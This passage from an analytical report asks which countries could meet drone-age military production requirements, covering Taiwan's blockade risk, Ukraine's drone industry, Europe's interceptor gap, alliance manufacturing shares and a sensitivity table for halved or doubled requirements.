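ITIF finds that Taiwan's computer and electronics industry is nearly 13 times as large as expected from its share of the world economy. The industry provides about two thirds of Taiwan's advanced output. Taiwan could make drone electronics for itself and its allies without relying on China, but it imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could shut down its factories.

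### Making conquest too costly

To pass the third rule, a country only has to be able to make a great power's losses from conquering it exceed the gains. Eight of the countries pass because they have nuclear weapons: the United States, China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, India, Israel and North Korea.

A country without nuclear weapons qualifies if it can meet the drone requirement and keep supplies coming in. Ukraine does, since its small drones have helped to stop a much larger army and parts can reach it across its land border with the EU. It hopes to make many more drones, and claims it could produce over 30 million drones and robots a year with enough foreign money (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*).

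Iran, Turkey, Germany, Japan and South Korea would probably meet the requirements as well, though nobody has tried to conquer any of them recently. Taiwan and the two Gulf states are doubtful, because Taiwan is vulnerable to blockade and the Gulf states depend on a few power stations and desalination plants that missiles can reach. So between nine and 14 of the 16 cases pass. Most of these countries could not disarm a major rival, and Ukraine and Iran could not prevent their enemies from attacking.

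### Europe and a wider alliance

If Europe acted as one, it would be close to the United States in size. The EU and the United Kingdom together have a manufacturing output of $3.0 trillion a year, slightly more than the United States, and use about 3,100 TWh of electricity a year. Germany, Italy and France alone install 37,300 robots a year.

Europe is also converting more of its industry to arms production. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) reports that arms revenues grew at all 27 large European producers in 2025, and that at least 15 were expanding production or planned to. The German company Rheinmetall has sold its civilian businesses or converted them to make weapons.

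Interceptors remain Europe's main gap. France and Italy make the Aster 30, but most European countries that want to stop ballistic missiles also rely on Patriot. If Europe made 50 interceptors a month, it would join the countries that pass with the benefit of the doubt. Ferguson nevertheless counts Western Europe among the clear losers from drones and AI because of its outdated armed forces, weak AI industry and internal disputes, but thinks Ukraine could be Europe's greatest asset. Adding Ukraine would give Europe a proven drone force, though around 30 governments would still have to agree on what to buy and when to fight.

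A wider alliance of the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea would produce 43% of the world's manufacturing output, about one and a half times China's share. It would include Dutch makers of chip tools, Japanese robot makers and European suppliers of Patriot materials. It might pass the strictest rule at the production levels used here, though no member could do so alone. At higher volumes, rare earths would limit it. A hundred million drones a year would need 4,000 tonnes of magnets, perhaps half of what rare earths refined outside China could provide.

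The five requirements also leave out ships, which would matter in a Pacific war. American Affairs cites a US Navy estimate that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. Most of that capacity is for civilian ships. South Korea and Japan are the only other countries that build large ships in comparable numbers, which makes them more valuable to the United States than their share of manufacturing suggests.

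### Doubling or halving the requirements

The table shows how many countries meet the requirements if every required quantity is halved or doubled. The lower number in each cell leaves out countries with weak data or unproven forces, and the higher one includes them. The two Gulf states count as one.

| | Half | As stated | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at home | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| With allies and imports | 1–3 | 1–3 | 0–2 |
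| Conquest too costly | 9–14 | 9–14 | 9–14 |

Halving the requirements changes little because most countries miss more than one. India would then have enough robots but still too few interceptors. France or Israel might have enough interceptors but would still have too few robots.

Doubling the requirements would rule out South Korea, which would need a third more robots and about 880 TWh of electricity. The United States might also fall short. Its robot installations would pass 40,000 next year at the current growth rate, but it would have to make 100 interceptors a month (1,200 a year) within two years. If Patriot production grows steadily towards 2,000 a year in 2030, it will reach about 1,250 in 2028, which is just enough.

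Only the United States and China, the pair Ferguson names, meet the requirements if the quantities required are high, countries have access to imports, the American missile expansion stays on schedule and the Chinese military fights well. If the quantities are lower, South Korea also qualifies. The case for only two countries is stronger if countries are judged against each other rather than against fixed quantities. To defeat the United States or China, another country would have to outproduce it or fight far more effectively, and no single country besides these two manufactures even a third as much as the United States.
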